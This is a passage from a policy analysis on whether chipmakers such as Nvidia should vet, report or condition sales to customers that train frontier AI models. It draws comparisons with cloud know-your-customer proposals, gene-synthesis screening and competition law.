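The argument for responsibility is strongest for the few laboratories that train frontier models mainly on Nvidia's chips, especially those in which Nvidia has invested. Nvidia knows who they are and would be hard for them to replace, and their safety policies are public or easy to request. For these customers, the objections that chips have many uses and that a supplier knows little about them mostly fail. The objection that Nvidia lacks the authority to judge safety still applies. Nvidia can check whether a laboratory meets standards set by others and press the laboratory to fix obvious gaps, but it shouldn't decide for itself which models are safe.

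When a laboratory rents chips from a cloud company, Nvidia knows less than the cloud company about what the laboratory trains. Nvidia's main responsibility is to find out whether the cloud company checks its largest tenants. It can reasonably demand these checks from a neocloud. It has less leverage over Google and Amazon, but it should still try.

Smaller developers are a harder case. A laboratory with 2,000 GPUs can train a fairly capable model, and even a modest model can be dangerous in a field such as biology. But there are far more of these customers, other suppliers could more easily serve them, and Nvidia often won't know what they are doing. It would be reasonable for Nvidia to act on clear warning signs, but excessive for it to investigate every small customer.

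For all other customers, the arguments against responsibility are stronger. A university that buys 500 GPUs to simulate the climate, for example, has given Nvidia no reason for concern, and a safety questionnaire would waste both sides' time.

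## What have other suppliers promised about their customers?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft are in much the same position as Nvidia. Each designs AI chips, builds its own models, supplies compute to other developers and has published a safety framework. Anthropic, for example, trains its models partly on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips while competing with both companies' models. If safety frameworks normally covered a supplier's customers, these three companies' frameworks would be the most likely to do so.

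### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

None of the three frameworks sets any condition on what customers train.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers "first party frontier model development at Microsoft". It also applies when Microsoft fine-tunes (further trains) another company's model with more than a third of the compute used to train it originally. If Microsoft doesn't know how much compute the original training took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is as much as DeepSeek needed to train V3 from scratch.

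Above that line, Microsoft tests the model for early signs of dangerous abilities and repeats the tests at least every six months. It promises to pause development if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. A customer could do the same amount of fine-tuning on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, without triggering the tests or the promise to pause, even though Microsoft would bill the customer for every hour of GPU time.

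Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines frontier models by how their abilities compare with those of "other Google models", and its tests and safeguards apply only to Google's own. Google also makes recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that some safeguards do little for society unless every relevant company adopts them. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends very strong security, which it says the whole field must adopt. Google could ask the companies in that field that buy its compute for the same security, but the framework doesn't include such a request.

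Google also has a selfish reason to care about its customers' safeguards. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it may consider whether other companies' models are equally capable and less protected, because its own release would then add little risk. One of those models could have been trained on Google's chips, so a careless customer could, in principle, lower the standard Google applies to itself.

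Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, issued for the Paris summit in February 2025, covers "frontier models developed by Amazon". Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a report to the OECD, says the company applies the safety framework to Nova, its own family of models.

According to an appendix on security, Amazon has built its main computing service so that its own staff can't get into the machines customers rent. This protects a laboratory's unreleased model from theft by someone inside Amazon, but it also stops Amazon from inspecting a training job. The same appendix describes teams that look for fraud and abuse on Amazon's cloud and "block or evict bad actors as needed". So Amazon does remove customers for misconduct, but its framework doesn't treat reckless training as misconduct.

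Nvidia's omission is therefore the norm. This is only a weak defence, because the companies probably never considered the question separately. They were all working from the Seoul commitments, which concern models. Microsoft also notes that its 2026 revision brought the framework's scope into line with regulations, which apply to developers. The omission also matters more in Nvidia's case, because selling compute is nearly all of its business, while renting it out is a minority of Google's.

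### AMD and Intel

AMD and Intel don't appear to have published a safety framework. Neither signed the Seoul commitments, and neither is among the twelve companies in METR's December 2025 list. Both have released only small AI models. AMD's Instella, for instance, has 3 billion parameters, far too few for the laws on frontier models to cover it. Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent large clusters to OpenAI, aren't on the list either. Samsung, which makes memory for accelerators, signed the Seoul commitments but isn't on the list.

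Intel promises in its human rights principles that if it learns of a concern that a business partner is using its products in human rights abuses, it will restrict or stop business with that partner until it is highly confident that the abuse isn't happening. This public commitment makes sales conditional on what customers do with the chips, which is more than Nvidia offers in its safety framework.

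Intel can keep its promise without doing much, because it commits to acting on what it learns but not to looking. Ukrainian civilians suing Intel over chips found in Russian missiles say it ignored years of warnings. Still, Intel has conceded that a maker of general-purpose chips can reasonably cut off a customer over how its chips are eventually used.

### What cloud companies have offered

In May 2023 Microsoft proposed far more oversight of compute than any supplier has since put in a safety framework. Its paper *Governing AI* endorsed OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's call for the government to license the most capable models. Developers would have to notify a regulator before large training runs, assess the risks and let outside experts test the model.

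Microsoft argued that a regulator could enforce such a system only by also licensing the data centres. To get a licence, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety, and perhaps show that it complied with export controls. Microsoft borrowed the idea of know-your-customer checks from banks, which must also watch for suspicious transactions. Under its proposal, an AI developer would have to "know the cloud" by using a licensed data centre, and in sensitive cases the data centre would have to know who was using the model.

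Microsoft's most relevant suggestion was that operators might report "substantial uses of compute that are consistent with large training runs" to a regulator, which would investigate further. The operator would only have to notice that a customer had, say, kept 20,000 GPUs busy for two months, and report it. It wouldn't have to look at the data or decide whether the training was safe.

Microsoft was in a good position to know that this was practical, because it clearly knew who was using the supercomputer it had built exclusively for OpenAI, and what for. The same paper described that machine, which was in Iowa and had more than 10,000 GPUs.

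One reason for caution about the proposal is that licences are expensive to get, so they would favour companies as big as Microsoft, although Microsoft said that smaller operators and the developers themselves should be able to qualify. Another is that Microsoft was offering to support a law, which is a much smaller commitment than checking customers on its own. Three years later, its framework contains no reporting of customers' training runs. The proposal also gave no duties to chipmakers, since the lowest layer it regulated was the data centre.

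Cloud companies' terms of service typically forbid illegal activity, attacks on other computers and content that exploits children. Some also restrict how customers use AI. Microsoft prohibits customers from using its generative AI services to harm people or society, including by deliberate manipulation. But that rule applies to finished AI services. A customer who rents bare GPUs and trains a model with poor safeguards probably isn't breaking anyone's standard terms.

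Microsoft has shown that a cloud company can use its own business records to enforce its terms, without reading a customer's files. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft reviewed its records, including how much storage the customer was using, and found evidence that supported parts of the story. In September it cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft acted only after journalists had done most of the investigating, so the case is little evidence of whether it would have found the problem by itself.

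### The customer checks Washington proposed

In January 2024 the US government tried to make some checks compulsory. The Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers run "Customer Identification Programs", and BIS pointed out in announcing the proposal that other industries already had similar requirements. The law firm Blank Rome describes three main parts:

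- Cloud companies would have to verify who their foreign customers were.
- Commerce could restrict or forbid access by particular foreign customers, or by customers in particular countries.
- Cloud companies would have to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

Commerce seems never to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still lists it as proposed, based on a copy made in March 2025. The training requirements relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, but the identification requirements rest on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the government could still revive them.

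The 2024 proposal would have covered a Chinese company renting GPUs in Virginia, which the remote-access rule of November 2026 appears not to cover. Neither would have applied to an American laboratory, though California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have. But the November rule will force many cloud companies to learn more about their customers. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping customers from China and the other listed countries on separate compute from everyone else. An operator can't do that without finding out who owns each customer, and asking the largest ones what they are training would then be a fairly small addition.

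### How DNA suppliers screen their orders

The best precedent for a supplier checking its customers comes from gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Biologists use this DNA to develop vaccines, drugs and industrial enzymes, but the same service could supply part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 the Guardian had a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London to show how easy this was.

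In 2009 five leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol, though no law required them to. The US government published guidance in 2010, which was also voluntary.

Under the protocol, a company checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered DNA sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins. It also compares the protein the DNA would produce, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. When the software finds a match, a trained biologist reviews it, because many harmless genes resemble dangerous ones.

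The company also verifies the customer's identity and institution and checks both against government sanctions lists. If the order contains something dangerous, the customer has to show a legitimate need for it. If the customer can't do so convincingly, the company refuses the order and may report it to the authorities.

Checking both the customer and the sequence works better than checking either alone. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a sequence that would be alarming if an anonymous buyer ordered it. Without the customer check, the company would have to refuse both orders or fill both.

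The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This self-reported figure is several years old, so it deserves some scepticism. Even if it is right, it doesn't measure safety, because someone who wants to avoid screening needs only one company that doesn't screen.

Independent tests have been rather discouraging. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that nearly all the companies they tested, including most of those in the consortium, had shipped disguised orders they should have stopped. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software often missed versions of dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's makers on a fix, which caught far more of these versions but not all.

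Screening probably stops careless and unskilled buyers, but it is much less reliable against an expert who is trying to evade it. It is still worth having because it raises the skill an attacker needs and gives the companies something to improve. The Microsoft team could measure the failure and help repair it because the protocol existed and the companies were already using the software.

American policy still doesn't directly require most DNA suppliers to screen their orders and customers. In 2024 the Biden administration published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy DNA from suppliers that declared they did this screening. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to make compliance verifiable. The officials missed the deadline, and no replacement had appeared by the start of 2026. The White House's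 AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for federally funded institutions to use only suppliers with strong screening, and for enforcement rather than voluntary declarations.

None of this applies to a private company spending its own money. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for the suppliers. The industry still relies mostly on the voluntary protocol it adopted seventeen years ago.

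### What a chip order reveals

Gene synthesis shows that competing suppliers can agree to check their customers before the law requires it. How far this applies to chips depends on what the supplier can see, how many suppliers there are, who pays, and what a refused customer does next.

| | DNA order | Rented compute | Chip order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier inspect it for danger? | Yes, by reading the sequence before making it | Partly, from the size and length of the job | No |
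| How many suppliers are there? | Dozens, plus machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory | A few giants and many neoclouds | One with roughly two thirds of the market, and a few others |
| Who bears the cost of checking? | The supplier, often on a small order | The operator | The supplier, on orders worth up to billions of dollars |
| What happens after a refusal? | The customer can quickly try another company | The customer looks for another cloud with free capacity | The customer waits, rents, switches to other chips or turns to smugglers |

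The biggest difference is what the supplier can see. A DNA order fully describes the product, and the product itself might be dangerous. The supplier has to read the sequence to make the molecule, so it can compare the sequence with a list of known dangers before shipping anything. If it finds part of a regulated virus, it knows what the problem is and what to ask the customer.

If a weather service and an AI laboratory each order 20,000 Blackwell GPUs of the same model, they receive identical chips. Nvidia can see the size of each order, who is buying and where the chips are going. Any danger would come from the program and data that the laboratory loads months later, and the laboratory may not have written that program when it places the order. No database of dangerous chip orders could exist, because a chip order contains nothing equivalent to the sequence in a DNA order.

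This problem gets worse over time. A DNA company checks each new sequence, and a customer who wants a different one has to place another order. A GPU can run any number of programs over several years, and its owner can switch from weather forecasts to language models without asking Nvidia. A check at the point of sale covers only what the buyer intends at the time. A cloud company is better placed to monitor use because it deals with the customer for as long as the job runs, which is a good reason for Microsoft to have put the reporting duty on operators.

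The half of the DNA protocol that concerns the customer carries over much more easily. A chip seller can verify a buyer's identity and ask for evidence of a legitimate purpose. Gene synthesis companies use the ordered sequence to decide which customers to question closely. A chip seller has to rely on the size of the order, which is a poor guide because the weather service would get the same questions as the laboratory. But very few organisations order 20,000 GPUs, so a seller can question all of them, while a DNA company with thousands of orders can't interview every customer.

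Screening customers also costs less, relative to the size of an order, for chipmakers than for DNA suppliers. A gene of a thousand letters costs roughly $100, so paying a biologist for an hour of screening can wipe out the profit on an order. As DNA gets cheaper, screening takes up a larger share of the price, and a company that skips it can undercut one that doesn't. An order for 100,000 GPUs at $45,000 each is worth $4.5 billion. If Nvidia spent $200,000 investigating the buyer, it would spend about 0.004% of the price.

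A refusal also has more effect when there are fewer suppliers. A customer turned away by one DNA company can order the same sequence from another that afternoon, which is why the AI Action Plan recommended that these companies share information about suspicious customers. An AI laboratory that Nvidia turned away might need a year or more to replace the order. Chip sellers can also miss more than DNA screeners, who can fail by missing a single small order. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, so a seller could overlook a few boxes and still detect a frontier training run.

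But a more effective refusal also does more damage when it is wrong. A DNA company that mistakenly refuses a biologist delays their work by a few days, but a laboratory that Nvidia mistakenly refuses could lose its place in the industry, perhaps to a competitor in which Nvidia owns shares. A chip seller would therefore need stronger evidence than a DNA company before refusing a customer, even though it has less evidence available.

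The gene synthesis companies avoided part of this problem by agreeing on a screening protocol, which each member applies to its own customers before deciding for itself whom to refuse. Chipmakers could copy that arrangement with less legal risk than a shared blacklist would carry, and far fewer companies would have to sign than in gene synthesis to cover most of the market.

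## What could a chipmaker promise, and would it work?

A chipmaker could make at least five kinds of commitment about the customers that train frontier models. From weakest to strongest, it could promise to:

1. publish how it vets large buyers;
2. identify the final user of every large order;
3. report very large clusters to a government body;
4. sell at scale only to developers with a published safety framework;
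5. suspend supply or support after a serious safety breach.

Each promise needs a definition of "large", so it helps to know how many chips a frontier training run takes.

### How many chips a frontier run takes

For example, a training run that reaches California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would need about 32,000 H100s. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, but chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so a well-run job might average 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that speed, the run takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. Dividing this by the roughly 7.8 million seconds in 90 days gives the number of chips.

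The same work takes far fewer chips with Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin. Nvidia specifies a peak of 4,000 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 17,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Developers already train with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of V3. The table assumes that every chip averages 40% of its peak.

| Chip and number format | FLOP per second in practice | Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | Power for the site |
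|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 8,000 | 20 megawatts |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 1,800 | 5 megawatts |

The 8-bit row is optimistic, because some steps of training still need more precise numbers and a faster chip is harder to use fully. A developer using Rubin would probably need 1,800 to 8,000 GPUs, which would fill 26 to 112 of Nvidia's racks.

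The table covers only the final run. Developers also run experiments and make false starts, so a project may use two to four times as much compute as its final run (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*).

Few customers place orders this big. Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025. If it had sold them all in lots of 32,000, it would have had only about 92 orders to check, each worth nearly $1 billion at roughly $30,000 per chip. Egan and Heim point out that even a cloud computing purchase worth tens of millions of dollars usually involves negotiating with a sales team, so the supplier hears about it in advance. They also expect most customers to need either far less compute than a frontier developer or at least as much. If they are right, a threshold would catch few customers by accident.

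There are also few developers. When Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it started with seven companies it knew had enough hardware, including Nvidia.

### Why the size of an order reveals less than it used to

An established laboratory can start a frontier run without ordering more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The 32,000 in the example are about 2% of that. Watching for big orders is therefore a good way to spot a newcomer, but it gives little warning of what OpenAI will train next.

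Renting weakens the signal further, because the chips may have been installed years before the laboratory rents them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a competing frontier developer. The deal required no new chip sales.

A developer that wanted to hide could also buy chips through several companies, keeping each order too small to attract attention, and then pool them. Egan and Heim describe a similar tactic in American banking, where customers began splitting up their cash deposits once banks had to report any above $10,000. Splitting is harder with chips, since training works best on one large cluster with fast connections. A chipmaker could make it harder still by adding up the orders for each ultimate owner and each building, instead of looking at each invoice separately.

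As chips get faster, a threshold based on the number of chips lets more computing power go unchecked. A promise to check every order above 30,000 chips would have covered the H100 cluster in the table but neither of the Rubin clusters. The 8-bit Rubin cluster would also fall below the 10 megawatts at which BIS advises sellers to look more closely at a data centre. The chipmaker should therefore set its threshold in operations per second, which is an easy change.

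Better training methods are harder to deal with, because they reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given ability. If they halve that number every year, then after three years a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with an eighth of the compute. A 90-day run would then take about 230 to 1,000 Rubin GPUs, which hundreds of ordinary companies could buy.

But the leading laboratories will meanwhile keep increasing the compute they use. Epoch AI reports that the compute used in frontier training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, although it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Order size should therefore remain a good sign of who is training the most capable models, but become a worse sign of who can reach any fixed level of danger. Some narrow models could also be dangerous without needing much compute, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial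 Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges.

### Researchers' case for using compute suppliers

Microsoft suggested customer checks for data centres in May 2023, and Egan and Heim worked out a detailed scheme that October. A cloud company would add up the FLOP each customer used, which it can calculate from billed chip-hours. It would get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of a threshold. By the time the customer reached the threshold, the company would have to know who owned the customer, what the compute was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. Otherwise it would cut the customer off.

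They preferred to put this duty on cloud companies because exported chips "cannot be retracted", while a cloud company can end a rental at any time. They left room to include hardware suppliers later, but thought the US government would probably need new legal authority to do so.

Sastry and colleagues made the broader argument for governing AI through chips. Chips can't be copied the way data, algorithms and finished models can. Large clusters are also hard to hide, their computing power is easy to measure, and only a few companies can make the parts. The paper's proposals include an international register of AI chips and a system in which several parties must approve a risky training run. Its nineteen authors disagreed about which proposals were desirable.

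They also explained why regulating finished models isn't enough. Running a copy of a model takes far less hardware than training the model did, and thieves can take the copy to a country that doesn't enforce the rules. So a supplier has the most influence before and during training.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out four roles for a company that provides compute: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by cutting off access. It concludes that cloud companies could probably tell whether a job was training a large model, and how much compute the job had used, from information they mostly already collected. A cloud company could not confirm which data a customer had used, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

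A chipmaker can keep records of sales and refuse the next order, but it can verify much less than a cloud company can. Its one advantage over a national cloud law is that it can put the same terms in its contracts in every country where it sells. Heim and colleagues warn that developers may move to countries with weaker oversight, but those developers would still need chips.

Recent papers disagree about what is holding these ideas back. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to building controls into hardware is adoption, not technology, because someone has to persuade Nvidia, AMD and others to take part before the law requires it. It adds that chipmakers would rather follow one international standard than different rules in each country. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises more doubts about the technology. It calls for chips that can show whether they are training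 a model or only running one, and finds that existing designs need to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (November 2026) still lists verifying what chips are doing as an open problem.

Each side is right about a different kind of promise. Nothing technical prevents a chipmaker from publishing its checks, asking who a customer's tenants are or sending a report to a government. A promise that depended on using the chips themselves to detect what was being trained on them would require better technology.

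### Publishing the checks and naming the user

A chipmaker could publish how it vets large buyers without learning anything new about them. It would state what size of order triggers a check, which documents a buyer has to provide, who makes the decision, and how many orders it refused in the past year. An outside auditor could then sample orders to check whether the company had followed its policy.

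Publishing a policy on customer checks would do very little directly about unsafe training, since the policy could be poor, and a customer could pass every check and still train a model recklessly. But it would make lapses easier to identify. With a published policy, outsiders could have told whether Nvidia broke its own rules when it approved Megaspeed in four days.

Identifying the final user is harder, because there may be several companies between Nvidia and the laboratory. Nvidia's contracts could require each buyer to disclose any customer above the threshold, and to put the same clause in contracts with its own customers. The duty to disclose would have to continue after delivery to cover cases like Colossus 1. Auditors could compare the cloud companies' disclosures with their leases and bills. Fleet Intelligence could confirm only that the machines were in the right place.

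The November export rule already pushes sellers to ask about tenants abroad. A voluntary promise would extend those questions to American data centres, where much of the world's frontier training takes place. Nvidia would then know who was training frontier models, though not how carefully. The main benefit would be finding unknown developers, since regulators can hardly ask for a safety framework from a company they have never heard of. Every stronger promise also depends on knowing who is doing the training.

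### Reporting very large clusters

To report a cluster, a chipmaker needs to know where it is, who owns it and how fast it is. The threshold for reporting could be the 10²⁰ operations per second that President Biden's executive order used, but clusters can now reach it with far fewer chips. About 5,700 Rubin GPUs using 8-bit numbers are enough, and Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt data centre, which has 40,000 of them, reaches seven times the threshold. A government would have to raise the threshold from time to time, or it would receive reports about many clusters that no frontier developer uses.

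In the United States, the reports would naturally go to the Commerce Department, which already receives reports on some foreign sales. Officials could check a chipmaker's report against the operator's account and the site's electricity use. If the chipmaker reported 40,000 GPUs at a site and the operator reported 10,000, officials would know to inspect that site.

A second source of information is more useful now that developers disclose less about their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and that companies increasingly withhold training code, parameter counts and dataset sizes. If a supplier's report showed that a company could easily have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, California could ask the company why it hadn't published a framework.

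Reporting doesn't stop any training, and its value depends on whether the government that receives the report has the staff to read it and the power to act. But it doesn't require the chipmaker to decide who deserves chips, which is a considerable advantage given the many objections to letting Nvidia decide.

### Selling only to developers with a safety framework

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection, proposed something similar to this promise in 2023. Egan and Heim report that he wanted the United States to limit sales of its best chips to buyers that accepted minimum standards. A chipmaker could adopt the policy without waiting for the government.

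The chipmaker would have to know who the developer was and whether the developer had published a framework. Confirming that the framework exists takes an afternoon, but an independent auditor with access to the laboratory would have to check that the developer follows it. The chipmaker could require the developer to hire that auditor. When the direct buyer is a cloud company, the chipmaker could make it apply the same condition to its largest tenants.

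The condition would have little effect on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which already publish frameworks, beyond discouraging them from withdrawing those frameworks. It would matter more for newer laboratories such as Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab, which were not on METR's list of companies with frameworks in December 2025.

If the condition required only that a framework exist, even one as thin as Nvidia's own would satisfy it. The chipmaker should therefore require specific contents, such as thresholds for severe risks, and take them from the Seoul commitments or from law so that it doesn't have to invent them.

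Of the five promises, this is the first that could change how a developer trains its models, because a developer without safeguards would have to adopt some to get chips. But it could still adopt good safeguards on paper and then ignore them.

### Suspending supply after a breach

A chipmaker could promise to suspend supply to a developer that seriously breaches its own safeguards. The developer might, for example, keep training a model after reaching its own condition for stopping, or conceal a dangerous incident from the authorities. The chipmaker will seldom be able to establish a breach by itself, but it could rely on a finding by a court, a regulator or an independent panel.

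After such a finding, the chipmaker could hold back new chips, spare parts and engineering help. The chips already in the laboratory's data centres would keep working, since Nvidia rejects kill switches, so the run that caused the breach could continue. A cloud company can act much faster, but *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that if AI agents operate the software that assigns jobs to machines, someone has to verify that an order to stop a job takes effect.

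Losing future supply would still hurt a laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If a laboratory growing at that rate received no new chips for a year, it would end the year with about a quarter of the compute it had planned. The threat of a cutoff is therefore a strong deterrent against misconduct that a laboratory can plan in advance, but a cutoff would be a poor way to stop a laboratory quickly in an emergency.

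The chipmaker should keep sending security updates to a laboratory during a suspension. Without them, thieves could more easily steal the laboratory's models, and a dangerous model is worse in the hands of thieves than in those of a suspended developer. The chipmaker should also warn the laboratory beforehand and allow an appeal, because a mistaken suspension could ruin a company.

### Would the laboratories buy other chips?

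A laboratory that disliked Nvidia's conditions could turn to AMD, Google or Amazon, or design its own chips. Some laboratories could make that threat more credibly than others. Most of the table comes from Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, which Epoch considers more tentative than its usual data.

| Laboratory | Compute, in H100-equivalents | Main chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Nvidia |
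| Anthropic | At least 1 million | Amazon's Trainium, with some Google TPUs and Nvidia GPUs |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under half of Google's 4 to 5 million | Google's TPUs |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Probably less than OpenAI | Nvidia |

A laboratory's reliance on Nvidia can change quickly. Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium chips on one campus in Indiana, and in April 2026 it signed deals with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts. Yet when it then needed compute quickly, it rented Colossus's Nvidia chips from xAI, despite having two other major suppliers.

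Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). The Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026) puts its share of the accelerator market at about 90%. The first figure is probably lower because it includes the chips that Google and Amazon make largely for themselves. That makes it a better guide to how much training Nvidia could influence, though the 90% figure is more useful for judging how few alternatives chip buyers have on the open market.

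Alternatives to Nvidia's chips are growing. Cailian Press reports that Google and Amazon now sell their chips to other companies, that OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom, and that Anthropic has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for other makers' chips. AMD's data centre revenue more than doubled to $6.7 billion in a recent quarter. But Nvidia's data centre revenue was sixteen times that in the quarter to October 2026. Cailian Press also reports that the big cloud companies still spend most of their capital budgets on Nvidia's products.

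Customers probably wouldn't leave Nvidia over having to disclose their tenants, but a laboratory might well leave, or at least speed up work on its own chips, if a rule could cut off its supply. Nvidia therefore has the most influence when its requests are modest, and it will probably have less in a few years. It has hardly any influence over Google, whose own chips make it the world's largest holder of AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

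If Google, Amazon and AMD adopted the same conditions, a laboratory that wanted to avoid them would have few other suppliers. Huawei would probably not join, but few laboratories outside China could get enough of its chips to train a frontier model.

### What competition law allows

Agreeing on conditions with rivals is the obvious way to get them to join, but it is risky under American competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines four ways AI laboratories might pause dangerous work. His distinctions apply fairly well to chipmakers that refuse dangerous customers.

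If each company decides alone to hold back, it runs little risk under the law against agreements in restraint of trade, because it has made no agreement. If the companies sign a contract to hold back together, a court may treat it as an agreement to restrict output, which is normally illegal whatever its purpose. A middle course is for each company to hire the same outside auditor and promise to stop when the auditor reports a failure. This still looks like coordination, but Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests could help persuade a court to weigh the benefits against the harm. If a law requires the companies to stop, they don't break competition law by obeying it.

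A chipmaker couldn't count on safety as a defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recounts how the Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the antitrust laws. Chipmakers that agreed to boycott a reckless laboratory would be making much the same argument. Courts are also especially hostile to joint boycotts by companies that control something their target needs to compete.

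Acting alone also carries some legal risk for Nvidia, because a separate rule forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means. That is another reason to apply the same written conditions to every large customer.

A shared protocol for checking customers, like the one in gene synthesis, would be legally safer than a joint decision about whom to refuse. Felstead notes that courts weigh the benefits and harms of standards bodies' work instead of condemning it automatically. To catch customers who split their orders between companies, Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. They recommend asking the competition authorities for guidance first.

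### Who should hold the power, and the information

Even a lawful policy could give Nvidia too much say over who may build AI. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the main dangers of governing AI through compute.

When chips are scarce, Nvidia already decides whose order to fill first, and it doesn't have to give reasons. Published conditions of sale would limit that discretion if they were specific and an outsider could check them. Vague conditions would widen it, because Nvidia could use "safety concerns" as a pretext for favouring its partners. Requiring customers to publish a safety framework with specified contents would leave little room for this abuse, whereas a right to refuse any laboratory Nvidia considers irresponsible would leave much more.

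Limiting Nvidia's power could also make these promises less effective. *The Closing Window* urges governments to keep the chip supply chain concentrated, because new chips are easier to track when they come from fewer sources. This recommendation mainly concerns chip factories and their equipment, but the same reasoning implies that competition among chip designers would make every condition easier to escape, even as it lowered prices and gave laboratories more choice. It would be odd to protect Nvidia's dominance for that reason, since a law could bind all its competitors instead.

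Customers will also worry about revealing secrets. A chipmaker needs only the user's identity, the site, the number of chips and the dates to keep most of these promises. Those details would still show a competitor how fast a laboratory is expanding, so Nvidia should keep them from its sales and investment teams or have them sent straight to an auditor.

More detailed monitoring would need more care. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents software that recognises training from telemetry, the readings machines produce as they run. It calls this a step towards "minimally invasive" oversight, and it is certainly less invasive than reading a customer's code. But if ordinary readings can expose a hidden training run, they are more sensitive than they look, and a laboratory would be right to ask who receives them.

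### How long a voluntary promise would last

A company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. Even legal duties achieve little if nobody enforces them. Egan and Heim recall that between 1972 and 1985, when regulators weren't enforcing the duty to report large cash transactions, American banks mostly neglected it. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply.

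A chipmaker could make its promise harder to abandon by writing it into contracts with server makers and cloud companies. Those contracts would bind the buyers for years, though they wouldn't stop the chipmaker from waiving its rights. The chipmaker could also publish an auditor's report every year, so that investors and lawmakers would notice if the reports stopped. Neither measure is a substitute for a law that carries penalties, but they would give lawmakers a working system to copy.

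### Which promises a chipmaker can keep alone

Nvidia could publish its vetting policy now without anyone's help. It could also start identifying the final users of its chips, although it would need cooperation from server makers and cloud providers and might have to begin with new contracts. Either promise would be useful even if no rival joined. If a few customers bought AMD's chips to avoid questions about who would use them, Nvidia would still know far more than it does now about who uses most of the world's AI compute.

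For cluster reporting to work, a government must accept the reports, keep them confidential and follow them up. Rivals don't need to take part at first, but a regulator would have limited information about Google's and Amazon's data centres until those companies reported too.

Requiring a safety framework would partly work even if only Nvidia did it. Newer laboratories and xAI would find it hard to replace Nvidia's chips, as would OpenAI for now, but Google could ignore the condition and Anthropic could shift more of its work to other suppliers. Rival chipmakers could each adopt a similar condition without making an agreement that might break competition law. Cloud companies would matter as much as chipmakers, because they would have to apply the condition to the laboratories that rent chips from them.

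A chipmaker shouldn't suspend a laboratory's supply on its own. It lacks the evidence to establish a breach and the standing to punish one, and the laboratory could look for another supplier during the suspension. The chipmaker could still promise now to honour the findings of a regulator or an independent panel, but that promise would have no practical effect on training until such a body exists.
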